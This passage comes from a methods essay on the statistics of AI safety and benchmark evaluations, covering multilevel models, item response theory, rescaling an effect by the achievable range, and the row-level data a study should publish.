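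Partial pooling also stops the largest test from dominating an average. In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every answer equally gives about 78 percent, while the multilevel estimate lies midway between the two domain scores.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares multilevel modelling with three simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they weren't. On an agent benchmark, multilevel estimates of the benefit of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

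American government researchers recommend similar statistical models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, these statistical models give narrower intervals for performance on similar new questions but require more assumptions. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83 percent on both a table reasoning task and a logic task, but they answered individual questions more consistently on the table task. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic task.

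These models usually work with log odds, which is a problem for contra-analysis. An intervention that cuts failures from 80 to 40 percent has an odds ratio of 0.17, while one that cuts them from 10 to 5 percent has an odds ratio of 0.47. The multilevel model would show an interaction even though the relative difference is −50 percent both times. Analysts can solve this by using the fitted model to predict failure rates with and without the intervention, under conditions that matter to the reader, and computing the relative difference from those predictions.

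Fitting such a model takes more skill than drawing from two beta distributions, because analysts have to choose priors and check that the simulation has converged. The choice of prior matters most when there are few conditions. With four models, the true standard deviation of the log ratios could plausibly be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.47. One HiBayES example uses a prior that puts 95 percent of its probability on a spread between domains of less than 0.2 log odds, but it has thousands of answers to outweigh that prior. In a small study of interventions, the same prior could hide real differences between models. In the clinical study, the models' log odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.58.

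One rule in *HiBayES* is unsafe for ranking. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as performing equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would call the earlier made-up interventions, with intervals of −64 to −0.4 percent and −33 to −27 percent, equivalent, when the wider interval shows only that one team ran a small test. Showing equivalence would require evidence that the difference between the two is no larger than some small amount.

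A multilevel model can't link studies that have nothing in common. Hardy, Azam and colleagues point out that priors will still produce an estimate of the difference between disconnected parts of the data, but the data can't support it. The filters, clinical prompts and agent teams in the worked comparison share no prompts, graders or interventions, so a multilevel model's estimate of how their effects differ would come from its priors.

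Weak links between studies also make comparisons less reliable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. About 76 percent of the variation in the results was beyond what chance would produce. The language model, the topic and the format (a conversation or a single message) together explained 82 percent of the variance between studies, though none was statistically significant on its own.

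Every study of a Claude model used conversations, and every study of a GPT-3 model used single messages. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. A regression can separate the effects of format and topic only by assuming that topic matters as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Hölbling and colleagues call these analyses exploratory because of the small number of studies.

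### Linking tests through the difficulty of their prompts

Schools can compare pupils who sat different exams by estimating how hard each question was. The method is called *item response theory*. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, apply it to six AI safety benchmarks, using the formula

probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

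Here θ is the safety of the model, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Researchers can put two tests on one scale by using prompts that appear in both or models that took both.

Suppose an intervention raises a model's θ from 0 to 1, and a is 1 for every prompt. On easy prompts (difficulty −3), the failure rate falls from 4.7 to 1.8 percent, a reduction of 62 percent. On hard prompts (difficulty 1), it falls from 73 to 50 percent, a reduction of 32 percent. A contra-analysis chart would show two very different effects for the same intervention, even though its effect on θ is 1 in both tests.

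This works only if the formula is right. When a is the same for every prompt, a fixed rise in θ is equivalent to a fixed odds ratio, and Xiao and colleagues' survey of medical trials gives reason to doubt that odds ratios stay the same when the baseline changes.

The formula also assumes that an intervention makes the model safer in general without changing the difficulty of the prompts, which isn't true of many interventions. For example, training a model on one family of jailbreaks may make those prompts easy and leave the rest as hard as before, so a single θ can't describe the result.

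Spagliardi and colleagues fit each of their six benchmarks separately instead of linking them. They call validation across benchmarks ill-posed because safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm, not one underlying ability. They also rank models rather than interventions. They show that a well-chosen subset of prompts can reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models. On every benchmark where a rank correlation above 0.90 was attainable, choosing prompts adaptively reduced the evaluation required by at least 80 percent.

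The paper also finds that θ separates models whose safety scores are close together near the top. On 1,000 prompts written by human attackers, models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differ by nearly five units of θ. This is less impressive given that the scores correspond to 43 failures and one failure, which are also easy to tell apart on a relative scale.

The main difficulty is that estimating a and b for each prompt takes results on individual prompts from many models. The six benchmarks had between 29 and 82 models each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses average scores instead, because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The paper acknowledges that, with this approach, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty practically doubles its weight. Results on individual prompts can also violate a usual assumption of item response theory. *AI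 Cartography* found that benchmark questions remained correlated after accounting for the abilities they were supposed to measure.

### Rescaling by the achievable range

Sometimes tests differ mainly in how much improvement is possible. Researchers then divide the effect by the gap between the control result and the best achievable one:

share of the gap closed = (control rate − treated rate) / (control rate − best achievable rate)

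An intervention's effect can be expressed as a share of the largest achievable improvement. In animal research, the *normalised mean difference* divides a treatment's effect by the difference between untreated sick animals and healthy ones, so 100 percent means a full return to health. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger AI model is trained on a weaker model's labels. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model reaches with correct labels that this training closes. When the best achievable failure rate is zero, the share equals the ordinary relative reduction in failures.

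The result depends heavily on that best rate. Suppose an intervention lowers failures from 30 to 18 percent:

| Assumed best achievable rate | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 15% | 80% |
| 20% | 120% |

In the last row, the intervention did better than the supposed limit, so the limit was wrong. This can also happen with the performance gap recovered, because its ceiling is just the score of another trained model.

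Rescaling is safest when the limit follows from how the test works. The news recommender could not avoid five false articles, so subtracting five from both arms rescaled the results against such a limit. The correction for a grader's false alarms has the same form, because even a perfect model would appear to fail at the false-alarm rate.

In other tests, someone has to choose the limit. A model that refuses everything never fails but is useless, so a fair limit might be the lowest failure rate a model can reach while staying helpful. Longjohn and colleagues note that random guessing can serve as the low end for accuracy, while the high end is harder to determine. For their analysis, they took the highest and lowest scores across bootstrap samples. Limits found this way depend on which models are in the comparison, so adding a model could change the other models' scores.

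Measuring the limit requires another study arm, and the interval for the rescaled effect should include the uncertainty in that measurement. If the control rate is close to the limit, the gap between them is nearly zero and the ratio becomes as unstable as a relative difference with a tiny baseline. Rescaling also treats equal steps toward the limit as equally valuable, although the last failures may be much harder to remove than the first. And it can't make an intervention's effect transfer from one model to another.

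### What a study should publish

All of these methods need data that researchers often leave out. Hölbling and colleagues had to drop four studies from their meta-analysis whose authors didn't provide the necessary statistics when asked.

The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row for every attempt, containing

- a code for the prompt and the kind of request
- the model, its version and its settings
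- the arm, with the full text or code of the intervention
- the attempt number
- the scaffold and its version
- the grader's verdict, and a human's verdict if there is one.

With such a file, other researchers can count the failures in each arm, pair the arms, recalculate the rates for fewer attempts and fit any of the models above. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that these data show whether individual questions work as intended and whether a benchmark measures one ability or several.

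Researchers can have good reasons not to publish everything. Afrasyab doesn't redistribute the models' raw answers because they contain licensed case descriptions, and a safety team may not want to release working jailbreaks. Publishing only the codes and verdicts avoids both problems, but outsiders then can't check whether the prompts belong in the test. Developers could let a trusted evaluator read a random sample.

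A team that can't release its row-level data can still report the number of failures and runs in each arm for every model, along with the paired counts if both arms used the same prompts. It should describe what the control arm contained, how many attempts it allowed per prompt, how it combined several attempts into one verdict, and when it decided to stop testing. It also needs to report the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each arm, with the number of human labels behind each figure.
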